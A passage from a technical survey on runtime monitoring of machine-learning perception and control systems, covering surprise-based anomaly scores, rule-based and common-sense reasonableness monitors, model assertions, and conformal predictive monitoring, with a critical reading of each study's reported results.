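Suppose the monitor gives a sofa a probability of 1/2, a television 1/4 and a cat 1/8 in a living room. Their surprisals are 1, 2 and 3 bits, which add up to a score of 6 for the scene. If an elephant with a probability of 1/1024 replaces the cat, the score rises to 13. The score also grows with the number of objects. Twenty objects with a surprisal of 1 bit each would score 20, more than the room with the elephant. A monitor for crowded streets would need to score objects individually or adjust for how many there are.

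Roy and colleagues tested layer 2 on 106,060 images, each with an object out of context, which they made by inserting objects into photographs from COCO, a large collection of everyday scenes. Layer 2 had an AUROC of 0.980, compared with 0.589 for the appearance network without the context network and 0.043 for softmax confidence.

An AUROC of 0.043 is far below chance and means the baseline almost always ranked the out-of-context cases as more normal than the ordinary ones. Reversing the score would give an AUROC of 1 − 0.043 = 0.957, so softmax confidence separated the two groups nearly as well as layer 2 did. The comparison still has some value, because an engineer couldn't have known to reverse the score without examples of out-of-context objects. But it doesn't show how much of the result depends on context. For example, the inserted objects may have been unusually large or clear, or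 they may have had visible edges, and a monitor could learn to detect such traces of editing.

The paper also reports how accurately the networks labelled objects:

| | Out-of-context objects | Ordinary objects |
|---|---|---|
| Appearance network | 69% | 77% |
| Appearance and context networks | 30% | 98% |

Context made the labels much more accurate for ordinary objects and much less accurate for out-of-context ones, because it favours whatever usually belongs in the scene. Roy and colleagues see the low accuracy as a good sign, since surprise is high where the context-based labels are wrong. But the monitored model may have labelled those objects correctly. If it performed like the appearance network, it would label 69% of the out-of-context objects correctly, so if all of them were flagged, about two in three of those alarms would be false.

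*Detecting out-of-context objects using contextual cues* (Acharya, Roy and colleagues, 2022) describes a similar pair of networks that outperformed competing methods. Its test set also consists of COCO images with added objects, so the same doubt about traces of editing applies. Neither study tests the central idea of the 2020 proposal, predicting the next sensor reading from a model that persists over time.

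### Surprise at predicted motion

*Measuring Surprise in the Wild* (Dinparastdjadid, Supeene and Engström, 2023), a paper from the self-driving company Waymo, uses predictions over time to measure how surprising other road users' movements are. A neural network trained on real traffic predicts several routes that a vehicle might take, with a probability for each route and a range of likely positions at each moment. The system later compares these predictions with what the vehicle did.

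Surprisal is awkward to use here because position is continuous. To get a probability, the system has to divide the road into cells, and halving the length of the cells adds about 1 bit to every surprisal. Even the most likely position then has a positive surprisal. Dinparastdjadid and colleagues therefore propose residual information, which compares the observed position x with the most likely one:

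residual information(x) = log [max p / p(x)]

With residual information, the most likely position always scores zero, and the size of the cells no longer matters. Suppose the predicted position along the road follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1 metre, and the vehicle is 3 metres from the most likely point. Its position scores 3²/2 = 4.5 with natural logarithms, or about 6.5 bits. If the prediction were less certain, with a standard deviation of 3 metres, the same position would score only 0.7 bits.

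They also adapt Bayesian surprise by comparing an earlier prediction with a current one for the same future moment. This can reveal a sudden manoeuvre before it has much effect on position. A car that brakes at 6 metres per second squared is only 0.12 metres behind its expected position after 0.2 seconds. If it keeps braking, it will be 4.3 metres behind one second later, so the prediction for that moment should already have changed considerably.

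Bayesian surprise also rises when events merely confirm one of several expected outcomes. Their second new measure, antithesis, therefore applies the formula for Bayesian surprise only to outcomes that were unexpected and have become more likely. An outcome counts as unexpected if its log probability was below the average for the earlier prediction.

Suppose a car has its turn signal on, and the network gives a 48% chance that it stays in its lane, 50% that it changes lanes and 2% that it brakes hard. If the car starts to change lanes, the new probabilities might be 1%, 98% and 1%. Bayesian surprise is then 0.9 bits, but antithesis is zero because a lane change was within expectations. If the car instead brakes hard and the probabilities become 5%, 5% and 90%, Bayesian surprise is 4.6 bits and antithesis is 4.9 bits.

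Dinparastdjadid and colleagues demonstrated the measures on two events recorded by Waymo cars: a vehicle suddenly cutting in front of another, and a vehicle braking abruptly during a right turn. Antithesis stayed at zero more often than Bayesian surprise, as the researchers had intended. When they compared each current prediction with an older one, the peaks in antithesis were higher and began earlier. Because both events were chosen for being surprising, they can't show how often the measures would cause false alarms in ordinary traffic.

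They also leave open how to decide which surprises matter, since a vehicle that stops unexpectedly on a parallel road is irrelevant to the car. A runtime monitor also has to find the cause of a surprise. The same score could come from a driver who swerved or from perception software that misjudged the vehicle's position, and only the second is an error by the monitored model. Checking whether other sensors agree, as Jha and colleagues suggest, could help tell the two apart.

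### Surprise at predicted features

A system can also predict the features of the next video frame, without identifying any objects. Jin, Lessa and colleagues (2026), in *DINO-Explorer*, use this approach to pick out interesting moments in video from an underwater robot. DINOv3, a large pretrained image model, turns each frame into a list of numbers z. A small network predicts the next list, ẑ, from the previous 50 frames. The anomaly score combines the squared distance between the two lists with the difference in their direction:

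s = ‖z − ẑ‖² + 0.5 · (1 − cosine similarity of z and ẑ)

When the robot turns, the whole image changes even if nothing has happened in the water. Jin and colleagues therefore estimate how far the image as a whole has moved and give the network this estimate as an extra input. The network can then predict the changes caused by the robot's own movement, so they no longer count as surprise. This imitates the efference copy, a signal that animals are thought to use to discount sensations caused by their own movements.

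The test used 178 minutes of video from oyster restoration surveys in the North Sea and 15 human reviewers. The reviewers first marked new or unusual events without seeing the system's output. They then watched a clip of each alarm for an event they had not marked, and accepted or rejected the alarm. Allowing for the robot's movement reduced false alarms by 45.5%.

The table compares four ways of choosing moments. Peak F1 combines the share of alarms that match a confirmed event with the share of confirmed events found.

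| Method | Peak F1 | Blindly marked events found | Alarms matching a blindly marked event |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction, allowing for movement | 62.2% | 47.5% | 11.8% |
| Prediction only | 46.4% | 46.3% | 12.0% |
| Difference from the previous frame | 59.5% | 48.2% | 11.3% |
| Fixed intervals | 19.5% | 26.5% | 8.6% |

Prediction alone did worse than measuring how much the features had changed since the previous frame, but prediction that allowed for movement did better than that measure by 2.7 points of F1. The three content-based methods were practically equal by the reviewers' blind judgments. When Jin and colleagues also counted alarms that the reviewers accepted in the second round, the share confirmed rose from 11.8% to 56.8%. Some of the added alarms were probably real events that the reviewers had missed, since people lose concentration when watching hours of murky water. But people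 may also be inclined to agree that a clip is unusual when a system has already picked it out. The blind figures are safer to rely on, and they show no clear benefit from prediction.

The system also keeps learning from every frame, which lets it adapt to gradual changes in the water, but it could also adapt to a clouding lens. It processed 4.4 frames a second on a workstation graphics card, too slow for video at 30 frames a second, and Jin and colleagues have not yet made it run in real time on the robot. They designed it to find events worth recording, so their results don't show how well the score would catch another model's mistakes.

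Their network predicts only one frame ahead. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) points out that errors can accumulate when a world model predicts further, because each prediction builds on the last. The survey adds that a system that plans by searching for the best predicted outcome may favour actions whose outcomes its world model overestimates. A monitor can then detect the error only after the system has acted and the sensors have recorded the result.

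*Certified World Models as Sensing Clocks* (2026) tries to avoid this delay. Its method calculates in advance how long the world model's predictions will remain valid and makes the system take a new reading before that time runs out. This helps when the system can vary how often it uses its sensors, but a new reading is useful only if the sensors can detect the hazard.

### Blind spots that cause no surprise

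A small prediction error shows that the world model agrees with the sensors, but both may be wrong. Jha and colleagues give the example of a car that cannot detect red cars. Its world model contains no red cars and predicts none. The next sensor reading matches that prediction, so the error stays small until the car hits a red car. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) raises the same concern about objects missing from the training data, which the sensors may consistently fail to identify.

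This objection is serious because the monitor fails without any sign of trouble. Adding a different kind of sensor partly addresses it. If only the camera software misses red cars, radar will still detect an object that the world model did not predict. Jha and colleagues assume that cameras, radar and other kinds of sensor fail independently, which is plausible for problems such as glare but less so when the same engineers trained the software for every sensor on recordings from the same roads.

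An undetected object can also be noticed when it blocks a known object from view. For example, if the system fails to detect a red car passing in front of a building in its world model, the building still disappears from view. Jha and colleagues suggested in a 2022 talk that the system should then add a probable obstacle to its world model. This wouldn't help on an empty road, where the car would block no known object.

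Sensors can also detect an object doing something that the designers left out of the world model. Uber's sensors detected the woman in Tempe, but the software made no allowance for someone crossing there. A world model with the same gap would have kept mispredicting her position. The repeated errors could have triggered an alarm, although none of the model's candidates would have explained them. *Rethinking World Models for Safety-Critical Embodied Systems* (2026) notes that better-calibrated probabilities can't recover a hazard that the model can't represent. It recommends checking the model's critical assumptions during operation and having a separate component enforce safety limits.

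Jha and colleagues' main reply is that developers must find shared blind spots before release by testing the system in simulation. The developers create a scene, so they know exactly what it contains. They generate the sensor data the scene would produce, let the system build its world model from the data, and compare that model with the original scene. If the system cannot detect red cars, every red car in the scene will be missing from its model. The developers would repeat this millions of times, sometimes adding rain or fog. Jha and colleagues expect this to take far less driving than a search for extremely rare failures, because a systematic blind spot affects many scenes.

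The reply is convincing for objects that the simulation includes and depicts realistically. If one simulated car in a hundred is red, a million cars will include about 10,000 red ones, and their absence would be hard to overlook. But developers who never thought of an overturned truck will probably leave it out of both the training data and the simulation. The system could also recognize simulated red cars and still miss real ones in evening light.

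Jha and colleagues proposed the comparison in their 2020 paper but have not shown that it works in practice. The slides from their 2022 talk mention some experimental validation of the architecture but give no results for the comparison. Roy and colleagues ran their tests on collections of still images, without a simulated world.

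## Checking predictions against rules and common-sense knowledge

An expectation model learns from data what usually happens. People can also write expectations down as rules, such as "a mailbox cannot cross a street" or "an object should not vanish for one frame and then return". Engineers can read and correct these rules, and when a prediction breaks one, the broken rule explains the alarm.

### The Meta-Cognitive Loop

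In 2004, fifteen driverless cars took part in a desert race organized by DARPA, the research agency of the US military. Every car met a situation it was not prepared for, and several got stuck on an embankment. Schmill, Oates and colleagues, in *The Role of Metacognition in Robust AI Systems*, argue that engineers can't list all such situations in advance, but that a car with a model of its own abilities could at least detect that something had gone wrong. They propose the Meta-Cognitive Loop (MCL), a component that engineers attach to an existing system. The system supplies expectations about its own behaviour, and MCL then repeats three steps:

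1. Note: compare sensor readings and internal values with the expectations.
2. Assess: if one is violated, estimate the likely cause.
3. Guide: choose a response, and try another if the violation recurs.

Suppose an agent has learned by trial and error where to find a reward on a grid. As it moves into the reward's square, it expects its horizontal position to fall by one, its vertical position to stay the same, and a reward to arrive. If someone has moved the reward, both positions are as expected but no reward arrives. The cause could be a faulty sensor or an outdated model of the grid. MCL estimates the probability of each cause with a Bayesian network, a diagram that links causes to effects with probabilities. If the model is probably outdated, the agent can learn faster, explore more, or erase what it has learned and start again.

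MCL favours responses with a low expected cost, which it calculates by multiplying a response's cost by its probability of failure. Suppose starting again costs 10 and has a 90% chance of working, while learning faster costs 2 and has a 40% chance. Their expected costs are 1 and 1.2, so MCL would start again. The formula counts only the cost of failed attempts, so a response that is certain to work has an expected cost of zero, however high its actual cost.

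Learners with an early version of MCL outperformed standard ones when researchers changed the rewards. But Schmill and colleagues acknowledge that the designers of such a simple learner could have anticipated its few possible failures and programmed the responses directly. They hypothesize more broadly that AI systems fail in a limited number of ways, so that one general list of causes and remedies could serve many systems, but the grid experiments don't test this.

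MCL also can't detect a change that doesn't violate any of its written expectations. To catch such changes, Paisner, Perlis and Cox added a statistical check in *Symbolic Anomaly Detection and Assessment Using Growing Neural Gas*. In a simulated delivery service, they removed the ability to unload planes and kept only the deliveries that were still possible, so every remaining plan was valid. The monitor detected the change because the frequency of facts such as "this package is inside a truck" changed. It could also distinguish this fault from an inability to unload trucks.

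### Choosing which expectations to check

Researchers later built MCL's three steps into MIDCA, a software architecture for agents that applies them both to events in the world and to the agent's own reasoning. An agent that checks everything it expects will raise many pointless alarms, so Dustin Dannenhauer and others who worked on MIDCA have studied which expectations are worth checking. Muñoz-Avila, Dannenhauer and Reifsnyder (2019), in *Is Everything Going According to Plan?*, compare several kinds:

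- Immediate expectations cover the effects of the last action and the conditions for the next one.
- State expectations cover everything the agent predicted about the world.
- Informed expectations cover the combined effects of the agent's actions so far.
- Regression expectations cover only what the goal and the rest of the plan require. The agent finds them by working backwards from the goal.
- Goldilocks expectations are for agents that have a plan but no stated goal. The agent works backwards from the combined effects of the whole plan.

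Suppose a robot has to turn on two beacons. It plans to open a gate, drive through it to beacon 1, turn that beacon on, drive to a junction, then drive to beacon 2 and turn it on. The table shows which events the robot would detect at the junction with each kind of expectation.

| Event | Immediate | State | Informed | Regression | Goldilocks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Someone turns off beacon 1 | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
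| Beacon 2 loses power | No | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| The gate closes behind the robot | No | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Mud appears away from the route | No | Yes | No | No | No |

Only the changes to the beacons threaten the goal, and regression expectations detect exactly those changes, but they require a known goal and a complete plan. Checking fewer facts also reduces the amount of sensing needed. Muñoz-Avila and colleagues report that agents with informed expectations did less sensing than agents with state expectations and still achieved all their goals. For a perception model, all these checks may reveal a wrong prediction only after the agent has acted on it.

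MIDCA also applies expectations to reasoning. *Computational Metacognition* (Cox, Mohammad and colleagues, 2021) represents each expectation as a mental state, a process and the state that should follow. For example, if the agent has a goal and runs its planner, a plan should then be in memory. In another example, a gardening agent doesn't know that herbicide also kills neighbouring plants, so it sprays weeds and then finds a native plant dead. The agent should then be able to explain the plant's death. When it can't, this expectation fails too, and the agent sets a goal to learn more about spraying.

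Any explanation satisfies the expectation, even a wrong one such as blaming another gardener. Muñoz-Avila and colleagues note that human experts also have to supply these expectations.

### Reasonableness monitors

Leilani Gilpin developed reasonableness monitors, which check a model's predictions against common sense, and describes them in her MIT doctoral thesis, *Anomaly Detection Through Explanations* (Gilpin, 2020). The monitors need only the model's output, so they can work with a model whose internals are secret or too complex to interpret.

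The monitor uses ConceptNet, a public database of everyday facts such as "a dog is an animal", and a short list of basic physical actions that the AI researcher Roger Schank devised to represent the meaning of sentences. It would check the description "a mailbox crosses the street" as follows:

1. Split the sentence into an actor (mailbox), a verb (crosses) and an object (street).
2. Follow links in ConceptNet from the verb to the nearest basic action, here MOVE.
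3. Link the actor to a broad category such as person, animal, vehicle or object. A mailbox is an object.
4. Apply the rule for the action. People, animals and vehicles can move by themselves but other objects can't, so the description is unreasonable.

The monitor returns this verdict with its reason. If the description adds "in a hurricane", the basic action becomes PROPEL, because a storm can push a mailbox, and the verdict changes to reasonable.

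Gilpin tested the monitor on 100 descriptions she had written, half of them unreasonable. It misclassified 18, raising 10 false alarms and accepting 8 unreasonable descriptions. Gaps and errors in ConceptNet caused 14 of the mistakes, and the sentence parser caused the other 4. In one case, the monitor accepted a description of a hamburger crossing the street because ConceptNet listed a hamburger as food and food as an animal.

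*A Self-Monitoring Framework for Opaque Machines* (Gilpin and Kagal, 2019) extended the method to driving decisions, with rules from the Massachusetts driver's manual. This version judged all 24 test cases correctly. The cases were every combination of four traffic-light states, three manoeuvres and the presence or absence of a pedestrian, so a complete set of rules should get them all right. In addition, 100 people rated how convincing they found 40 of the explanations, with an average of 3.94 out of 5. The ratings are weak evidence of accuracy, since an explanation can be convincing and wrong.

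A more basic limitation is that a reasonable prediction can still be false. If a model labels a dog on the road as a pedestrian, the monitor will accept the label because pedestrians cross roads. Gilpin recognizes this problem with image captions, which often describe an ordinary scene that isn't the one in the picture. She had not tested the monitor on captions written by a model.

### Reconciling subsystems that disagree

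Gilpin's larger design, Anomaly Detection through Explanations (ADE), puts a reasonableness monitor around each part of a machine. A synthesizer then compares the monitors' verdicts and reasons. When these conflict, it applies a list of priorities, with passenger safety at the top. Passengers count as safe if the car makes no sudden change and no large, moving object is close.

Gilpin demonstrated ADE on a simulation of the 2018 Uber crash. The monitor for the vision system flagged the system's output as unreasonable because one object can't be a vehicle, a bicycle and something unknown. It recommended giving that output less weight. The monitor for the lidar, which measures distance with laser light, accepted the lidar's report of a large moving object and recommended avoiding it. The monitor for the car's controls detected no problems and recommended continuing. The synthesizer identified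 the lidar's object as a threat, so it rejected the recommendation to continue and recommended that the car slow down and veer.

ADE used the disagreement sensibly, but Gilpin had prepared much of the input. The simulator couldn't show a person pushing a bicycle, so she altered the lidar data to match one, and she wrote the changing labels herself. The demonstration therefore shows that the rules lead to a good decision when the lidar detects the object clearly.

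She also tested ADE on nuScenes, a collection of self-driving car recordings with hand-labelled objects. In each frame, she gave half of the objects a wrong label or a slightly wrong size. For example, she relabelled a pedestrian as a traffic cone, and ADE flagged it as too tall. The table gives averages over ten runs on 18,538 labelled objects, as shares of all objects.

| How ADE handled disagreement | Correct verdicts | False alarms | Missed errors |
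|---|---|---|---|
| Reported every subsystem's alarms | 85.6% | 7.1% | 7.3% |
| Always preferred one subsystem | 88.9% | 7.9% | 3.2% |
| Gave priority to safety | 93.5% | 4.8% | 1.7% |

Giving priority to safety clearly helped. Since half of the objects had wrong labels, this version missed about 3.4% of the errors and flagged about 9.6% of the correct objects. The false alarms would matter more on a real road, where errors are rarer. If 100 objects in 10,000 were mislabeled, ADE would catch about 97 of them but also flag about 950 correct ones, so about nine in ten alarms would be false. Random labels are also easier to detect than a real model's mistakes, which tend to be plausible. Gilpin looked for a trained model whose errors on nuScenes she could use, but didn't find one.

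### Model assertions

A simpler approach is to write a short program for each kind of mistake a model is known to make. Kang, Raghavan and colleagues (2020), in *Model Assertions for Monitoring and Improving ML Models*, call these programs model assertions, after the checks that programmers put into ordinary software. An assertion takes recent inputs and outputs and returns a severity score, where 0 means it found no problem.

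Many assertions check consistency over time. The developer writes one function that identifies an object from frame to frame and another that lists the properties that should stay the same, then sets a minimum duration T. By default, the assertion allows an object to appear or disappear only once within T seconds, so it flags a car that appears, vanishes and returns within that time.

Kang and colleagues wrote six assertions, each at most 60 lines of code. They then inspected 50 randomly chosen alarms from each assertion to count how many involved a real model mistake.

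| What sets off the alarm | Alarms with a real mistake |
|---|---|
| A face in a TV news scene changes identity, gender or hair colour | 100% |
| A heart-rhythm diagnosis changes and changes back within 30 seconds | 100% |
| A vehicle vanishes from a video and returns | 96% |
| A vehicle appears in a video only briefly | 88% |
| Three detected vehicles overlap heavily | 100% |
| Lidar and camera detections don't match | 98% |

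These results are impressive for such short programs. But even with fifty correct alarms out of fifty, the true share of false alarms could still be about 6%, and the news recordings came from a set already known to contain problems. The assertions also caught mistakes that a confidence score would miss, such as errors in the traffic video that had higher confidence than about 94% of all detections.

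The inspection covered only alarms, so it doesn't show how many mistakes the assertions missed. For example, a consistency check would miss the error if a model gave an object the same wrong label in every frame. An alarm about mismatched sensors shows only that at least one of them is wrong.

A consistency assertion could have helped in the Uber crash. With T set to 2 seconds, it would have raised an alarm 4.2 seconds before impact, when the software's label for the woman first changed from "vehicle" to "other" and back, as long as the assertion identified her by position rather than by the software's own tracking.

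Developers can also use the alarms to improve the model. When a car vanishes for one frame, software can fill in its position from the frames before and after, then add the corrected frame to the training data. Retraining on 1,000 frames, 750 of which had set off the flicker alarm, raised the traffic model's score on a standard accuracy measure from 34.4 to 49.9 without any new human labels.

### Gaps in the rules

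A gap in the rules can cause false alarms or missed failures, depending on whether the monitor rejects or accepts predictions by default. Gilpin's monitors reject a description unless some fact or rule supports it, so they raise false alarms about true events that their facts and rules don't cover. Model assertions accept any prediction that doesn't break a rule, so they miss failures that no rule covers. Assertions are easier to add to a working system because each new one affects only the predictions that break it, but passing them is weak evidence that a prediction is right.

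Gaps are easier to find in written rules than in a neural network that has learned what to expect, because nobody could find them by reading the network's weights. ADE's definition of a threat, for example, requires the object to be moving, so a truck that has stopped in the car's lane doesn't count. An engineer can see this by reading the rule and can correct it in one line.

But someone has to write and review the rules. Gilpin's script extracted 221 possible rules from the driver's manual, and she kept only 90. *Agentic World Modeling* (2026) also points out that explicit constraints can test only part of common sense. A rule can detect a predicted cup that falls through a solid table, but no list of rules covers everything people know about cups and tables.

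### Language models as a source of common sense

Language models contain far more everyday knowledge than ConceptNet, and a current model would be unlikely to mistake a hamburger for an animal. Researchers have therefore begun to use language models for common-sense checks. In driving, most of this work concerns semantic anomalies, in which familiar objects appear in unusual arrangements.

The published results are still mostly qualitative. *Evaluation of Large Language Models for Anomaly Detection in Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) tested several models on real driving scenes that people had classified as anomalies. The paper presents them as a possible complement to a car's other systems but gives qualitative observations instead of error rates. *Action-Conditioned VLM Monitoring for Autonomous Vehicle Semantic Anomalies* (2026) describes a two-stage monitor built on a model that processes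 both images and text. The paper tests the monitor on generated videos of paired scenarios and calls the evaluation exploratory. Neither study establishes how often such a monitor would raise a false alarm in ordinary traffic.

A language model used as the judge is also harder to inspect than written rules. Its knowledge is stored in its weights, which nobody can read line by line, and the explanation it generates for a verdict may not be the real reason. Some designs therefore use the language model only to interpret the situation and apply explicit rules to reach the verdict. *RvLLM* (2025), which checks the output of language models, uses rules that express specialist knowledge in the form "if A and B, then C". A language model determines which conditions hold in a given text, and the system derives the consequences by ordinary logic.

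*Hybrid AI Patterns* (2026) describes a stricter arrangement for extracting facts from documents. The language model has to support each proposed fact with a quotation. A program accepts the fact only if the quotation occurs in the document and the fact is of a kind allowed for that type of document. Otherwise it rejects the fact and records the reason. This catches invented quotations, but it doesn't ensure that the model has interpreted the text correctly. If a medical record contains "no history of asthma", a model could propose that the patient has asthma and quote "history of asthma", and this would pass both checks.

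## Forecasting failures before they happen

Predictive monitoring estimates from a system's present state whether it will violate a requirement within a set time, so that there is still time to act, for example by switching to a simpler backup controller. It can warn of an accident even when all the sensor readings are ordinary. Suppose a car with a learned controller approaches a stopped lorry on a clear day. Each camera image resembles the training data and the car labels every object correctly, but it will hit the lorry unless it brakes within two seconds. A monitor that checks for odd inputs would not raise an alarm. Predictive monitoring also differs from measuring surprise at predicted motion, which compares a forecast with what a vehicle has already done.

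### Learning from simulated violations

An engineer could answer the question by simulating the system forward from its current state, but this is often too slow to do during operation. Cairoli, Bortolussi and Paoletti (2021), in *Neural Predictive Monitoring under Partial Observability*, use a method that does the simulation beforehand:

1. Define the unsafe states and a time limit. For a pendulum balanced on a cart, a tilt of 30° or more is unsafe.
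2. Simulate the system from many starting states. Label a state "unsafe" if the simulation reaches an unsafe state within the time limit, and "safe" otherwise.
3. Train a neural network to predict the label.
4. Run the network on simulations kept out of training, and train a second, simpler classifier to tell its wrong predictions from its correct ones by how uncertain they are.
5. In use, let the network predict and the second classifier reject uncertain predictions.

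The network needs less than a microsecond per prediction, and the uncertainty check takes up to 2 milliseconds.

Sensors rarely measure everything about a system, so Cairoli and colleagues gave the monitor only noisy and usually incomplete observations. One version predicted the label directly from these observations, while another first reconstructed the full state and then classified it. The two-step version usually did better, because it could also learn from the true states that the simulator provides. The table gives its results for five of the six simulated systems, each tested on 10,000 sequences of observations.

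| System | What the monitor observes | Accuracy | Wrong predictions rejected | All predictions rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum on a cart | Energy only | 98.4% | 91% | 10.0% |
| Coupled oscillators | 2 of 4 variables | 99.7% | 100% | 3.5% |
| Three water tanks | All 3 levels | 98.9% | 96% | 10.5% |
| Enzyme reactions | 6 of 7 variables | 99.2% | 100% | 6.1% |
| Helicopter | Altitude, 1 of 28 variables | 99.8% | 100% | 4.0% |

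For the helicopter, the network made 16 mistakes and the second classifier rejected all of them, along with about 390 correct predictions. For the pendulum, the network labeled ten violations "safe" and the second classifier did not reject them. Retraining on cases the monitor had rejected lowered the average rejection rate from 9% to 6%.

These are good results for so little information, but the test cases came from the same simulators as the training data. If the real cart has more friction than the simulated one, some labels will be wrong, and the rejection rule can't detect these errors because it learned from the same labels. The forecasts were also short, from 1 to 20 simulation steps. And because the requirement is built into the labels, changing the limit from 30° to 20° means relabelling the data and retraining the network.

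### Conformal prediction

The second classifier measures uncertainty with conformal prediction, which Vladimir Vovk and colleagues pioneered in the 1990s. The method converts a model's scores into statements with a known error rate, for any model and any distribution of scores. It starts from a nonconformity score, a number that is higher when a case fits the model worse. For a model that predicts positions, this could be the distance between the predicted and actual positions. Engineers compute the score for each case in a calibration set, a set of cases with known outcomes that the model did not train on.

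With n calibration scores and an error allowance of δ, the cut-off is the kth smallest score, where

k = (n + 1)(1 − δ), rounded up

For 99 calibration scores and an allowance of 10%, k is 100 × 0.9 = 90, so the cut-off is the 90th smallest score. If a new case is no different from the calibration cases, its score is equally likely to have any rank among all 100 scores, so the probability that it exceeds the cut-off is at most 10%.

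Small calibration sets limit how low the allowance can be. With 8 scores and an allowance of 10%, k is 9, but there is no ninth score. The cut-off is then infinite, and no score can exceed it.

Engineers can also express a new score as a p-value:

p = (number of calibration scores at least as large + 1) / (n + 1)

If 4 of the 99 calibration scores are at least as large as the new one, p is 5/100 = 0.05. A score that ranks this high would occur at most 5% of the time if nothing had changed. Flagging every case with a p-value of 0.10 or less produces the same alarms as the cut-off at the 90th smallest score. (A series of p-values can also feed betting tests for gradual change.)

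Cairoli and colleagues compute one p-value for "safe" and another for "unsafe". A label's nonconformity score is one minus the probability that the network gives it. Suppose the network nearly always gave the correct label more than 95% in calibration, but now gives "safe" 60% and "unsafe" 40%. Both scores are unusually high, so the p-values might be 0.02 for "safe" and 0.01 for "unsafe". The prediction's credibility is the higher p-value, 0.02, and its confidence is one minus the lower, 0.99. The second classifier uses both credibility and confidence, so it could reject this prediction for its low credibility despite its high confidence.

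### From a forecast to a warning

Lindemann, Qin and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Prediction for STL Runtime Verification*, apply conformal prediction to forecasts of a system's path. Engineers write the requirement in signal temporal logic (STL), a formal language for rules about quantities that change over time. An example is "for the next two seconds, the altitude stays at or above 750 metres". A path's robustness ρ is positive if it satisfies the rule and negative if it violates it. For the altitude rule, ρ is the lowest altitude during the two seconds minus 750. The method has four steps:

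1. Train a network to forecast the rest of a path from the observations so far.
2. For each calibration path, compute R = ρ(forecast) − ρ(actual), which is positive if the forecast was too optimistic.
3. Set C to the conformal cut-off for these values of R.
4. In use, compute ρ for the current forecast, and warn unless it is greater than C.

Suppose there are 99 calibration flights, the allowance is 10%, and the 90th smallest value of R is 40 metres. If the forecast puts the lowest altitude at 810 metres, ρ is 60. Subtracting 40 metres for possible overestimation leaves a margin of 20 metres, so the monitor gives no warning. If the forecast is 780 metres, ρ is 30, and the aircraft could end up 10 metres too low, so the monitor warns. Because the network predicts the path rather than whether the aircraft will break the rule, engineers can change the rule without retraining the network. They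 only need to recalculate C.

Lindemann and colleagues tested this with an allowance of 5%. In an F-16 simulator with 5,680 calibration flights, the forecast was too optimistic by more than C in 4 of 100 test flights, and no flight that the monitor cleared broke the rule. They also simulated two controllers steering a car through a long bend, with 200 calibration drives each. The forecast was too optimistic by more than C in 5 of 100 drives for each controller. With one controller, the monitor cleared a drive in which the car then strayed too far from the centre of its lane.

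The error rates match the theory well, but the guarantee limits missed violations only as a share of all runs, not as a share of violations. If 1% of flights break the rule, a monitor that never warned would still meet a 5% allowance. To be useful, the allowance has to be well below the rate of violations, which takes many calibration runs when violations are rare. The guarantee also doesn't limit false alarms. If the forecasts are poor, C is large and the monitor warns about almost every flight.

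Another version of the method calibrates the forecast at every future time step, which helps engineers identify which part of a rule is at risk. To keep the total error allowance at 5% over 200 steps, each step gets only 0.025%, so the method needs at least 3,999 calibration runs. Lindemann and colleagues had enough runs for the aircraft but not for the car.

Another difficulty arises when several distinct futures are possible. A car at a junction might turn left, turn right or go straight, and perhaps only going straight is unsafe. A single interval for ρ that covers all three would run from clearly unsafe to clearly safe, so it would be little help. In *Conformal Predictive Monitoring for Multi-Modal Scenarios*, Cairoli, Bortolussi and colleagues (2025) generate many possible futures with a diffusion model, group them by manoeuvre, and calibrate a separate interval for each group.

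Calibrating each manoeuvre separately also prevents accurate forecasts of common manoeuvres from masking errors on rare ones. If 90% of cars go straight and the interval is always right for them, it can be wrong for every car that turns and still be right 90% of the time. But each manoeuvre then needs its own calibration data, and eight examples are too few to calibrate an interval that is allowed to be wrong 10% of the time.

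### When conditions change

Conformal prediction assumes that the calibration cases and the new case are exchangeable, meaning that reordering them doesn't change their joint probability. Without exchangeability, the new case's score may no longer be equally likely to take any rank among the calibration scores.

For example, suppose forecast errors on dry roads are spread evenly between 0 and 100 centimetres, so 10% of them exceed a cut-off of about 90. If rain adds 20 centimetres to every error, any error that would have been above 70 on a dry road now exceeds the cut-off. That is 30% of errors, while the monitor's stated rate is still 10%. This is a serious weakness because a monitor matters most when conditions change.

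One remedy gives more weight to the calibration cases that resemble current conditions. *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* (2019) weights each case by a likelihood ratio:

w(x) = (probability of x in use) / (probability of x in calibration)

If 20% of the calibration drives but 80% of current drives are on wet roads, each wet calibration drive gets a weight of 0.8/0.2 = 4 and each dry one 0.2/0.8 = 0.25. A wet drive therefore counts as much as 16 dry ones in setting the cut-off. Engineers can estimate these weights from unlabelled data, but they need a lot of it. *Conformalized Signal Temporal Logic Inference under Covariate Shift* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) estimates them for rules written in STL.

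Weighting can't help if the calibration set contains no wet drives. *A Systematic Review of Conformal Inference Procedures for Treatment Effect Estimation* (2025) also stresses the assumption that the relation between inputs and outcomes stays the same. Worn brakes would violate it, because the stopping distance would be longer at the same speed on the same road.

When conditions drift over time, engineers can give recent cases more weight without estimating a ratio. *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2022) proves that such weights can limit the loss of reliability, though they don't restore the full guarantee under arbitrary drift.

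Engineers can also raise the cut-off to allow for a limited change in conditions. *Conformal Signal Temporal Logic for Robust Reinforcement Learning Control* (2026) describes a monitor that does this and triggers a safety override if the worst path within the enlarged margin would break the rule. As a simple example, suppose the change shifts the probability of any event by at most 5 percentage points. Calibrating for a 5% error rate then keeps the true rate within 10%. With 99 scores, this moves the cut-off from the 90th smallest to the 95th. The limit is hard to choose because nobody knows beforehand how much conditions will change.

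An adaptive method, which Isaac Gibbs and Emmanuel Candès proposed in 2021, adjusts the allowance after each outcome:

new allowance = old allowance + γ × (target − error)

Here the error is 1 if the last score exceeded the cut-off and 0 if it didn't. With a target of 10% and γ = 0.01, one error lowers the allowance from 10% to 9.1%, which makes the monitor more cautious, and one success raises it to 10.1%. This method suits path forecasts, whose outcomes are known seconds later, but not image classification when the true labels never arrive. *Conformal Validity Guarantees Exist for Any Data Distribution* (2024) points out that adaptive guarantees are most meaningful in the long run. The monitor could make many errors in the first minutes of rain and still have a good average over a month.

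### Predicting when a robot will fail

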